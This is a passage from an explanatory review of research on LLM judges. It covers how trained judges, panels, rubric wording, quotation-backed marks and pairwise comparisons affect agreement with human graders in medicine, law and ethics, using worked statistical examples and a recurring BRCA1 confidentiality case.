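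3. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions that had reached the same verdict as the person, and fine-tuned the small model on them.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts, useful discussion, skipping needless discussion and keeping to the format.
5. To adapt the judge to a new field, they trained a small set of extra weights on 200–500 labelled examples.

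One question in the study asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take four hours. Both answers gave 16 hours. One model preferred the more clearly written answer, but another pointed out that both were wrong because the shirts dry at the same time, and the final verdict was a tie. The trained judge writes this kind of discussion by itself, which costs far less than running several large models.

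### Specialised judges in healthcare research

Healthcare researchers seldom use specialised judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used LLM judges. Of these, 43 used general-purpose judges and 6 used judges adapted to medicine. Some of those 6 only changed the prompt, so even fewer used judges trained in medicine. The review also lists fine-tuning in 11 studies, so some judges were probably trained in grading but not in medicine.

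OpenAI's GPT models served as judges in 36 of the studies, and 27 of those used no other model family. Li and colleagues warn that a GPT judge has the same gaps in its knowledge as the GPT model it grades. Human experts could catch errors that both models miss, but 13 studies involved no experts, and the rest used a median of three. The warning is plausible, but there is little data on how often the problem occurs, since only two studies tested whether judges favoured their own output.

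### Trained judges against general-purpose models

Qian and colleagues compared their judge with eight earlier trained judges and four general-purpose models. The table shows how often some of these models chose the correct answer from each pair on four benchmarks.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (general-purpose) | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
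| Skywork-Critic-70B (trained) | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B (trained) | 63.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 41.7% |
| JudgePanel (trained) | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 45.6% |
| JudgePanel, adapted to each benchmark | 77.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 46.7% |

DeepSeek-R1-70B, which has no special training as a judge, beat all eight earlier trained judges on every benchmark except RewardBench. JudgePanel, which is built on Qwen3-14B and trained as a judge, beat everything else in the comparison, so training can help, but not reliably. The main comparison doesn't include Qwen3-14B without this training, so it doesn't show how much of JudgePanel's lead comes from the training. All the other models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters, well below the current leading models.

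Trained judges can also do badly on criteria they weren't trained on. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) gave five specialised models yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether an answer could harm a company's reputation. Each did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model with a basic prompt.

That result is weaker evidence about judges than it seems. Four of the five models were safety filters, trained to spot a fixed list of kinds of harmful content. One of them, Granite 3 Guardian, beat Qwen on four of the six kinds of undesired content. Only Prometheus 2 was built to grade by custom criteria. It lost to Qwen on nearly every task, but the researchers asked it for yes-or-no verdicts, which it hadn't been trained to give, and mostly didn't supply the reference answers it relies on. One person labelled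 all 534 test items, and most were far simpler than a case like BRCA1.

### Tests in medicine, law and ethics

Few studies have directly compared a trained medical or legal judge with a current general-purpose model on long answers. The closest legal test is *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), in which 27 general-purpose models and a few legal ones marked German law exams. *GradeLegal* measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between marks much more heavily than small ones. On 16 public-law exams, with the same instructions and rubric, GPT-5 scored 0.85 and the legal model Saul-54B scored 0.16. The criminal-law exams were too long for Saul-54B to process.

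Saul has extra training in law but not in grading, so the result shows only that legal training isn't enough. A model trained on thousands of marked exams might do much better.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on human grades of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Before training, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.08 with the human scores. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.13, and adding preference training made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 reached 0.12 with no extra training.

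The best trained judge reached 0.18, but unlike GPT-5.5 it also saw human-graded examples while grading, which may explain part of its lead. Training mainly taught the models to use a wider range of marks. By the study's measure, at most 3.5% of the change in their scores was movement towards the human scores.

DeLucia and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which a medical model called OpenBioLLM-70B agreed with people 89% of the time about whether an answer was missing content. But this figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it may be high only because most of the answers were complete.

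There seems to be no such test for ethics. It is also unclear what to train an ethics judge on, because a judge trained on one group of ethicists' grades might learn their conclusions along with their standards.

### When a panel helps

A panel helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each judge gives the wrong verdict on 20% of criteria and the majority decides. If the errors are independent, a panel of three is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same criterion:

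3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel halves the error rate from 20% to about 10%, but the rate stays at 20% if the judges all make the same mistakes. The middle row of the table assumes that half of each judge's errors are shared, so 10% of criteria mislead every judge, and each judge independently errs on one in nine of the others.

| Judges' errors | One judge | Three judges | Five judges | Unlimited judges |
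|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Half shared | 20% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Averaging marks works in the same way. If every judge gives well-written answers five points too many, so does their average.

Asking a model to review its own first verdict is a poor substitute for a panel. When Biskupski and Kleber had six models do this, the results got worse with almost every combination of model and prompt.

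### Panels in medicine

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a panel of three LLM judges in MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks. They compared the panel's ratings with clinicians' ratings of 31 clinical notes and 25 answers to health questions. The panel agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other (intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43). The researchers conclude that the panel can stand in for clinicians.

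The evidence for the panel is weak. The 95% confidence interval for its score of 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the panel could be much worse than a clinician or considerably better. A formula that measures how similar a text is to a reference scored 0.44, almost as high. On the clinical notes alone, the panel scored only 0.31, compared with 0.46 between clinicians. The published comparison has no figures for single judges, so we can't tell whether using three helped.

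Other medical results give panels little support. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which pooling judges improved agreement with clinicians only slightly. In Real-POCQi, pooled judges matched the physicians' rankings less closely than Gemini or Claude alone.

Models that judge medical answers at least make different errors, which a panel needs. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models disagreed when scoring the same answers with the same rubric. Each was close to physicians on some of the five tasks but not on others, and none matched physicians' agreement with one another on all five. A developer with some physician grades could use them to choose the best judge for each task, which might work better than averaging good judges with bad ones.

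### The lowest of three grades

The claim that a panel can raise agreement with examiners by up to 0.15 comes from the German exam study. The researchers formed one panel of three larger open models and another of three smaller ones, and gave both a rubric and a sample solution. The table shows weighted kappa with the human marks.

| Grader | Criminal law (71 exams) | Public law (16 exams) |
|---|---|---|
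| Smaller models: best single member | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Smaller models: median of three | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Smaller models: lowest of three | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Larger models: best single member | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Larger models: median of three | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The gain of 0.15 came from taking the lowest of the smaller models' three grades in criminal law. Taking the median instead gave a gain of only 0.03. The lowest grade probably worked better because the models tended to grade leniently. Even the larger models' median was at least 2 points too high, on a scale of 0 to 18, for just over half of the criminal-law exams. An average can't remove leniency that all the judges share, but taking the lowest grade partly offsets it. The same rule would do harm if one judge were far too strict.

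GPT-5 alone beat both panels in both subjects. Panels of open models are still useful because a university can run them on its own computers and keep students' exams private. A panel also did the LLM grading in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, and Nagl reports that this grading passed the alternative annotator test. The experts' own agreement was only moderate, though, with a weighted kappa of 0.49.

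### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for a way to tell whether judges that agree are all right or share the same errors. Five LLM judges and three people graded 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of graders.

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
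|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as well as people did, with correlations of about 0.36 within each group. If judges and people had responded to the same qualities and made independent errors, a judge's scores would have correlated with a person's at about the same level. The correlation was 0.21, so the judges must have shared standards or mistakes that the people didn't. The gap was much smaller for task quality, the only rubric with requirements that a grader could verify. The study classes the other two rubrics as subjective, although spotting invented content is partly a matter of fact.

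The researchers then compared the judges' average scores with the average of two people's scores, holding out the third person as a benchmark. They report the results as angles, and the cosine of each angle is a correlation.

| Rubric | One judge | Five judges averaged | Projected limit for more judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
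| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Mukherjee and colleagues stress that no panel of these judges, however large, would match one person on the subjective rubrics. But the remaining gaps are small when measured as correlations, and five judges come close to one person on both of those rubrics. On task quality, five judges do better than one person.

Averaging helps human graders much more than LLM judges, because LLM judges share more errors that people don't make. If the human graders are interchangeable, the average of two people would correlate at about 0.53 with the average of two others on linguistic acceptability, well above the projected 0.40 for any number of LLM judges. So a second ethicist may help more than several extra LLM judges in grading whether the BRCA1 answer gives confidentiality due weight.

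These results come from only five judges, including the long-outdated GPT-4, and a more varied panel might share fewer errors. The gap between how much judges agreed with each other and how much they agreed with humans also varied widely by language, from 0.23 in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu. Still, high agreement among judges is not enough to show that they are right, especially since editing a rubric can raise it without raising their agreement with people.

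### Three control answers

Giving a judge answers whose grades are known in advance is a cheap way to check it. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, did this with 81 German public-law cases. Three open models graded AI-written legal opinions against a reference solution, and the median of their marks became the score. For each case, the researchers also submitted three control answers:

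| Control answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The reference solution itself | 100 |
| The reference solution to a different case | 0 |
| The facts of the case, repeated | 0 |

The second control is the most useful because it is expert legal writing that answers the wrong question. A judge that rewarded length, legal vocabulary or good structure would give it some credit. The same test on the BRCA1 case would need only a model answer, a good answer to a different ethics question, and the doctor's question repeated back.

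These controls are easy to pass because the judges had the reference solution and could recognise the wrong case without any legal judgement. Passing also doesn't show that a judge can tell a mark of 40 from one of 60, and most of the AI-written opinions scored well between the extremes.

As a partial check of the middle range, Al Zubaer and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, grade 21 of the opinions. It ranked them much as the panel did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But for each extra point the panel gave, Opus gave only about half a point more. Its comments suggest that the panel was too lenient about invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions. No human has graded the opinions, so Opus may instead have been too strict.

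Harder controls could test for such faults directly. In the BRCA1 case, a developer could take the model answer and change only the risk, from 50% to 5%, which should lower the mark for facts. Changing only the final recommendation should lower the mark for logic. Two good answers with opposite recommendations should get similar marks for ethics.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose other checks that need no expert, such as looking for missing scores or a judge that gives everything the same mark. When they tried these on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, they found answers cut off partway and one judge that reported invented content where no other judge did. They treat such checks only as a way to choose which judges are worth an expert's time.

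## How does the design of a rubric affect agreement?

Changing a rubric is usually cheaper than training a judge or paying for a panel. Some changes make LLM judges agree more with human graders, while others only make the judges agree more with one another.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and partial credit

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, found that LLM judges agreed more with experts when partial credit was removed. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 open-ended research questions, which three AI research systems answered. Nine experts and three LLM judges then marked the criteria as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The judges' macro F1 against the experts was 0.53–0.57, but rose to 0.72–0.76 when "partly satisfied" was counted as "not satisfied". The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity and doesn't help to separate good answers from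 bad ones.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the rise in F1, because the researchers merged "partly" and "not" afterwards instead of asking the judges again. Merging removes every disagreement between those two verdicts. Random guessing also gives a lower macro F1 with three equally common verdicts (about 0.33) than with two (0.5).

An invented example with 100 criteria shows how large the effect can be.

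| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partly | Judge: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: satisfied** | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| **Human: partly** | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| **Human: not** | 4 | 6 | 20 |

With three verdicts, the F1 scores are 0.74, 0.25 and 0.67, so macro F1, their average, is 0.55. If we merge the last two classes, both remaining classes score 0.74, so macro F1 rises to 0.74. This increase is about as large as the one in the real study, although nobody has changed a verdict. Kappa rises less, from 0.39 to 0.48. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less, is 0.59 with three verdicts and 0.48 with two, so partial credit looks better by that measure.

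In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a judge graded 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On the four criteria with ordered levels, it chose the exact reference level only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time.

Partial credit caused more serious trouble in a college chemistry exam, where it was a separate criterion. Students earned 2 points for fully explaining a relationship and 1 point for partially explaining it. On the partial criterion, the judge agreed with the human graders for only 5 of 32 students (kappa −0.39), the worst result on any of the exam's 27 criteria. The judge tended to give credit where the humans hadn't.

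The question's other criteria already add up to its highest recorded score, so the graders evidently never gave one student both full and partial credit. But the judge marked each criterion in a separate call. If it saw only "partially explains", it could reasonably pass a full explanation too, which may be why it disagreed with the graders. "Explains partially but not fully" would probably work better.

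### Scores from 0 to 5

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models' ratings matched people's most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs rated the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the models' and the students' average scores, for all items and for four of the benchmarks.

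| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues asked for one overall score per item and didn't test a yes-or-no scale, so their findings don't conflict with the case for yes-or-no verdicts. Sharma and colleagues graded single criteria and didn't test a 0–5 scale. A yes or no suits a single criterion such as "Gives the sister's chance of carrying the variant as about 50%", but a 0–5 scale may suit an overall mark for the moral argument.

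The advantage of the 0–5 scale is small and hard to explain. Raters could use fractions, so 0–5 wasn't coarser than the other scales. Agreement was lowest overall on the middle range, so it didn't steadily rise or fall as the range widened. With only 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The evidence is firmer that the scale affects marks on open-ended work. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and compared them. The scores for moral choices were nearly interchangeable, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.96, but the average for chatbot answers was only 0.74. It is therefore unsafe to treat a mark of 4 out of 5 for a long answer as equivalent to 80 out of 100.

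### Splitting a rubric into criteria

Results are mixed on whether splitting a broad question into narrow ones makes grading easier. Huynh and colleagues compared one overall score with a set of yes-or-no questions about each instruction, using 250 AI responses to written instructions. The table shows Kendall's tau between each judge and the human graders.

| Judge | One overall score | Yes-or-no questions, separate calls | Yes-or-no questions, one call |
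|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes", which explains the low figures in the last column. The smaller gap between the first two columns may come partly from tau itself, because yes-or-no human verdicts produce many ties, which can keep tau below 1 even for a judge that scores every "yes" above every "no".

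On student essays, the effect of splitting a holistic rubric into separate criteria on a model's agreement with people depended on the rubric and the model. For the one writing task of three that had a long, complicated rubric, splitting it raised GPT-4o's agreement (tau) from 0.44 to between 0.45 and 0.50 on four of the five criteria. On the two tasks with simpler rubrics, GPT-4o agreed less with people on every separate criterion than on the overall mark. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helps mainly when the original rubric is complex. GPT-4o's results fit that explanation, but Llama agreed with people more when it used the complicated holistic rubric than when it used any of the five separate criteria.

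Both judges are from 2024 and long outdated. The bias towards "yes" in particular may be weaker in current models, so a developer would need to test for it again.

### Examples and rewording

Huynh and colleagues also gave the judges some background and three sample essays, one good, one average and one poor. With separate calls, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 essay criteria. For example, tau for word choice in one task rose from 0.45 to 0.55. Llama gained little, and its agreement fell significantly on three criteria.

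Shorter examples can help too. Sharma and colleagues compared criteria with and without a few examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. The examples raised macro F1 on yes-or-no verdicts by 1 to 3 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then had a language model expand the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples. Macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, close to guessing. They suspect that the longer wording shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. The human verdicts were presumably still based on the original wording, so any shift in meaning would have counted as an error by the judge. A rewrite can also make a criterion easier to meet, as when broader wording raised every model's score on MoReBench.

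### Minor and major criteria

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges agree most on the criteria that matter most. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked reports that three AI research systems wrote on 65 questions about AI research. Experts had given each of the 931 criteria a weight from 1 to 3.

| Criterion weight | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 74.2% | 0.48 |
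| 2 (supporting point) | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| 3 (core finding) | 80.8% | 0.53 |

The judges agreed least on minor criteria, but no better on core criteria than on supporting ones. For the top-scoring system, however, kappa fell from 0.42 on minor criteria to 0.31 on core ones, although raw agreement rose from 73% to 77%. Both judges probably passed most of that system's core criteria, which lowers kappa, so the drop doesn't mean that they found these criteria harder to judge.

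These figures compare two LLM judges with each other, but Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern between LLM judges and people, who disagreed less often on mandatory criteria than on optional ones. A minor criterion may be vaguer because its author gave it less thought, or harder to judge because it concerns a detail that an answer only touches on. In either case, its low weight limits how much a disputed verdict changes the score.

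### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If several judges read the same answer and disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a model could find and fix such wording without any human grades. They used five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had five steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into short clauses. The medical rubric already consisted of 34 separate criteria, so it stayed as it was.
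2. The judges marked a fifth of the data clause by clause.
3. For each clause, the researchers calculated how often two judges gave different verdicts.
4. The editor rewrote the most disputed clauses, at most five per rubric and never more than half. It saw the answers that had split the judges and their reasons, and some clauses also gained examples.
5. The judges graded the remaining data with the original and edited rubrics.

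Almost any edit to a rubric might raise agreement, for instance by adding examples. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. The experiment covered news summaries, medical answers and chat replies, and used 129,770 requests to the judges.

| Task | Agreement among judges, compared with the original | Agreement among judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
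|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| Medical answers | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Chat replies | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The first two columns of figures are differences in Krippendorff's alpha. The last column uses Kendall's tau for summaries, macro F1 for medical answers and a rank correlation for chat replies.

On summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with each other, while rewriting other clauses didn't. Rewriting the disputed clauses didn't clearly bring the judges closer to the experts, though. The 95% confidence interval for the change in tau runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so the edit could have helped or hurt slightly. None of the changes on the other two tasks met the standards Han and Kim set in advance.

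Judges agreed slightly more with the human graders when using the rubric with control edits than when using the one with rewritten disputed clauses. This was true on all three tasks, but none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from chance.

Han and Kim point out that the editor doesn't know which reading of a clause the human graders had in mind. Suppose two judges disagree about whether the BRCA1 answer "weighs" confidentiality against harm. One passes any answer that mentions both, and the other wants a reason for putting one first. The editor can make them agree more by choosing either reading, but if the ethicists meant the other one, the judges will agree on the wrong standard. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human grades or the original instructions to decide how to fix them.

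The medical result is a weak test of the method. The editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the verdicts, so even a large improvement on them would have barely changed the total. The physicians also often disagreed with one another. Since the editor and three of the judges were Claude models, the edits may have suited those judges better than others.

In a simpler rewrite, the editor went through the whole rubric once without knowing what the judges disputed. This changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every task. The editor had instructions not to add requirements, which may be why this rewrite did much less harm than the expanded criteria in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

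Han and Kim also found an easily fixed wording problem in a medical criterion that passes an answer only if it does *not* ask the user a follow-up question. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Its explanation correctly stated that the answer should fail, but it then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, made the same error without giving a reason. Writing the criterion as "asks a follow-up question", with a negative weight, would avoid the double negative.

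### Dropping disputed criteria

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, remove disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. They give each criterion a score based on how often all the judges agree about it:

score = (1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + all answers)

A criterion scores 9/12, or 0.75, if three judges agree on 8 of 10 answers, and 10/12, or 0.83, if they agree on 9. The strictest cut-off tested was 0.80, which would drop a criterion with the lower score and keep one with the higher.

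On a set of legal tasks, filtering the criteria raised the judges' kappa with human graders from 0.604 to 0.743. The judges' verdicts stayed the same, but the filter removed some of the criteria they had disagreed on, so the two figures come from different sets of criteria. On financial reports, the same cut-off removed more than half of the criteria. Chen and colleagues don't report how many remained on the legal tasks, so it's unclear how much of the original rubric the higher kappa covers.

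Agreement among judges also poorly predicted which legal criteria they marked as people did. The correlation was only 0.13, compared with 0.56–0.59 on financial reports, where the judges were compared with another LLM instead of people. The filter didn't correct the judges' leniency either. They passed 56–63% of the legal criteria, while the human graders passed 47%.

Requiring the judges to agree on every answer would be much worse. Chen and colleagues give the chance that a sound criterion survives such a rule:

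P = [(1 − ε)^K + ε^K]^M

If three judges each assess 15 answers and have a 5% chance of giving the wrong verdict on each one, only about 10% of sound criteria would be kept.

No study has tested whether filtering removes ethical criteria first, but some results suggest it might. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, the two judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts that called for critical analysis, such as assessing limitations, and on 14–15% of those that called for a list or for depth. Physicians also disagreed slightly more often on HealthBench's value-laden criteria. One strict filter that Chen and colleagues tried kept no high-risk criteria from one set of outputs. "High-risk" there means matters such as breaking a compliance rule, so this result is only indirect evidence about ethics.

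The breadth of a criterion probably affects agreement more than its moral content does. Two judges would seldom disagree on whether an answer "mentions that the sister may not want to know", even though that criterion is about ethics. They are much more likely to disagree on whether it "weighs the patient's confidentiality against the harm that silence could do to the sister", or on the logic criterion that the advice must follow from the reasons given.

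If a filter removed only the criterion on weighing, the ethics checks would fall from 5 of the rubric's 13 points to 2 of 10. The remaining ethics criterion asks for a less intrusive way to protect the sister. An answer could meet it by suggesting another conversation with the patient, without discussing why confidentiality matters. The judges' agreement would probably improve, but the grade would no longer measure the moral argument well. It would be safer to send disputed ethics criteria to a specialist and to check how much weight the factual, ethical and logical checks each keep after filtering.

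### Marks that need a quotation

Another approach keeps the criterion and asks the judge to support its verdict with a quotation. The RULERS system, which Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested mainly on essays and summaries, works in three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist, which then stays the same for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. Software checks that the evidence is really there.
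3. A formula fitted to 200 human-graded texts converts the results to the human scale.

On school essays with GPT-4o as the judge, RULERS reached a weighted kappa of 0.71 with human graders, while the best of four other methods reached 0.49. However, the other methods lacked the third stage of RULERS, a conversion formula. When the researchers added this formula to two of them, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge, those two methods reached 0.54 and 0.55 on essays, compared with 0.71 for RULERS with the same judge. On summaries, RULERS led by only 0.40 to 0.39.

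Leaving out the quotations lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.05 on the four sets of texts, and each drop was within the margin of error. Leaving out the final step, which matches the scores to the spread of human scores, lowered kappa by 0.04 to 0.11. All the judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 models, so newer models might gain more or less from either step.

Quotations still help anyone who checks the grading. A judge that passes the BRCA1 answer for weighing confidentiality against harm would have to quote a sentence that does so, and an ethicist could easily see whether it fits. Software can confirm that the sentence exists but not that it supports the verdict. Faults spread across an answer are also harder to show with quotations. To show that the advice breaks the answer's own rule, the judge would have to quote the rule, the statements that its conditions aren't met, and the final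 recommendation. Hong and colleagues leave criteria that depend on a whole text, or on what it only implies, to future work.

### Rewriting an ethics criterion

The BRCA1 criterion on weighing leaves a judge to decide what counts as weighing. A more specific version could read:

> The answer gives a reason for keeping the patient's confidence, names a harm that silence could do to the sister, and says what would make one outweigh the other.

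A judge could now look for three things and quote a passage for each. The table shows how four short answers would probably fare.

| Answer | Original wording | Specific wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Balance both women's interests carefully." | Judges may split | Fail |
| The flawed BRCA1 answer | Pass | Pass |
| "Tell the sister that a variant runs in the family. That isn't the patient's secret, so nothing has to be weighed." | Judges may split | Fail |
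| "Never break a confidence, even though the sister could die of a cancer that screening would have caught." | Judges may split | Fail |

Under the new wording, the first answer rightly fails because it names the problem without addressing it. But the third and fourth answers also fail, and both rest on defensible positions. The third is close to the British Society for Genetic Medicine's view of familial risk. The fourth treats confidentiality as a duty without exceptions, which is hard to reconcile with the English legal duty to balance both interests, but a separate criterion already covers the law.

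The original wording had the same bias, since "weighs" implies that the two interests should be balanced. The specific version only makes this bias easier to see and leads judges to apply it more consistently, so higher agreement between them would not make the criterion fairer.

Splitting it into three 1-point criteria would reduce the effect. The fourth answer would then earn a point for the harm to the sister, and a fuller version that explained why confidences matter would earn a second. But an answer that only listed one consideration on each side, without comparing them, would also earn a second point.

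The rubric's author could instead add "or explains why the two should not be weighed". The third answer would then pass, and so would a version of the fourth that gave its reasons. But judges would again have to decide what counts as an explanation, and some of the disagreement would return. For a test of advice to doctors in England, the stricter wording is reasonable because it matches the doctors' legal duty. An ethics exam needs the extra clause, even if the graders then agree less often.

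## Does comparing two answers work better than scoring each with a rubric?

A grader comparing two answers doesn't need a definition of a rubric term like "weighs". In a test on legal work, attorneys recovered the intended order of quality far better by comparing answers than by scoring them with rubrics. But much of that success was linked to the length of the answers, and a comparison doesn't show whether the better answer is good.

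### From choices to a scale

In comparative judgement, graders see two answers at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, then turns the choices into a score for each answer. It gives every answer a strength θ and assumes that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Suppose specialists compare three answers to the BRCA1 question, judging each pair 15 times. Answer A is correct and well argued. B is the consistent answer that puts the sister's risk at 5% and advises respecting the refusal. C is the original flawed answer.

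| Pair | Wins | Share won by the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10–5 | 67% |
| B and C | 10–5 | 67% |
| A and C | 12–3 | 80% |

If the strengths have to add up to zero, the best fit is 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C. The values of e^θ are then about 2, 1 and 0.5, so the model gives A a chance of 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, of beating B and 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, of beating C. These invented results fit the model exactly, but real results rarely do.

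The model can also estimate the odds for pairs that nobody compared. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, they imply odds of 4 to 1 for A against C. Graders therefore don't have to compare all 4,950 pairs that 100 answers form. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) re-analysed 101 sets of comparisons from many fields and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale.

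### Attorneys try both methods

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested comparing answers against scoring them with rubrics on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email about a merger. The tasks and their expert-written rubrics came from Harvey, a legal AI company. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer each task at three levels of quality ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate") on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance.

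The graders were 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between the methods, scoring three answers with the rubric on one task and comparing three answers in pairs on the next, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
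| Share of single judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The difference of 0.758 in the first row looks much larger than the 12.7 percentage points in the second, mainly because the first row pools many judgements. For each task, the attorneys compared each pair of levels about 17 times. If every comparison has a 66.9% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. A developer who can afford only one attorney should expect a difference closer to the one in the second row.

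The time saved also depends on how many answers there are. With three answers, both methods take three judgements. But if each of 100 answers took part in ten comparisons, the graders would make 500 comparisons, which would take 16 hours at the median speed. In the same time, they could score every answer twice with the rubric.

All eight LLM judges in the study also matched the intended order more often when they compared answers. For five of them, the table shows the share of single judgements that matched.

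| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

### Quality or length?

Claude Opus 4.8 seems to beat the attorneys by a wide margin, but the prompts written to get better answers almost always produced longer ones. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the attorneys' comparisons.

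To see how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answer in some pairs to make it the longer one. Twelve attorneys then judged 300 of these pairs, whose original versions they had already judged. The excellent answer won 43.7% of comparisons, down from 70.3%.

A simple model splits the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that doesn't:

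70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing is associated with length. Between answers of equal length, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 51% to 63%), a little above the 54.2% for rubric scores. But nobody has scored the lengthened answers with the rubrics, so it's unclear which method would do better if length were equal.

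The attorneys may have been right to favour longer answers. A longer legal memo can cover more exceptions, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers as well as lengthening them. Speed is also hard to interpret, because attorneys who judge by length can work quickly.

Experience may matter too. Comparisons beat rubrics by about 19 percentage points among attorneys with four to seven years of practice, but by only 5 among those with 20 years or more. The more experienced group had just seven people, so the difference could be due to chance.

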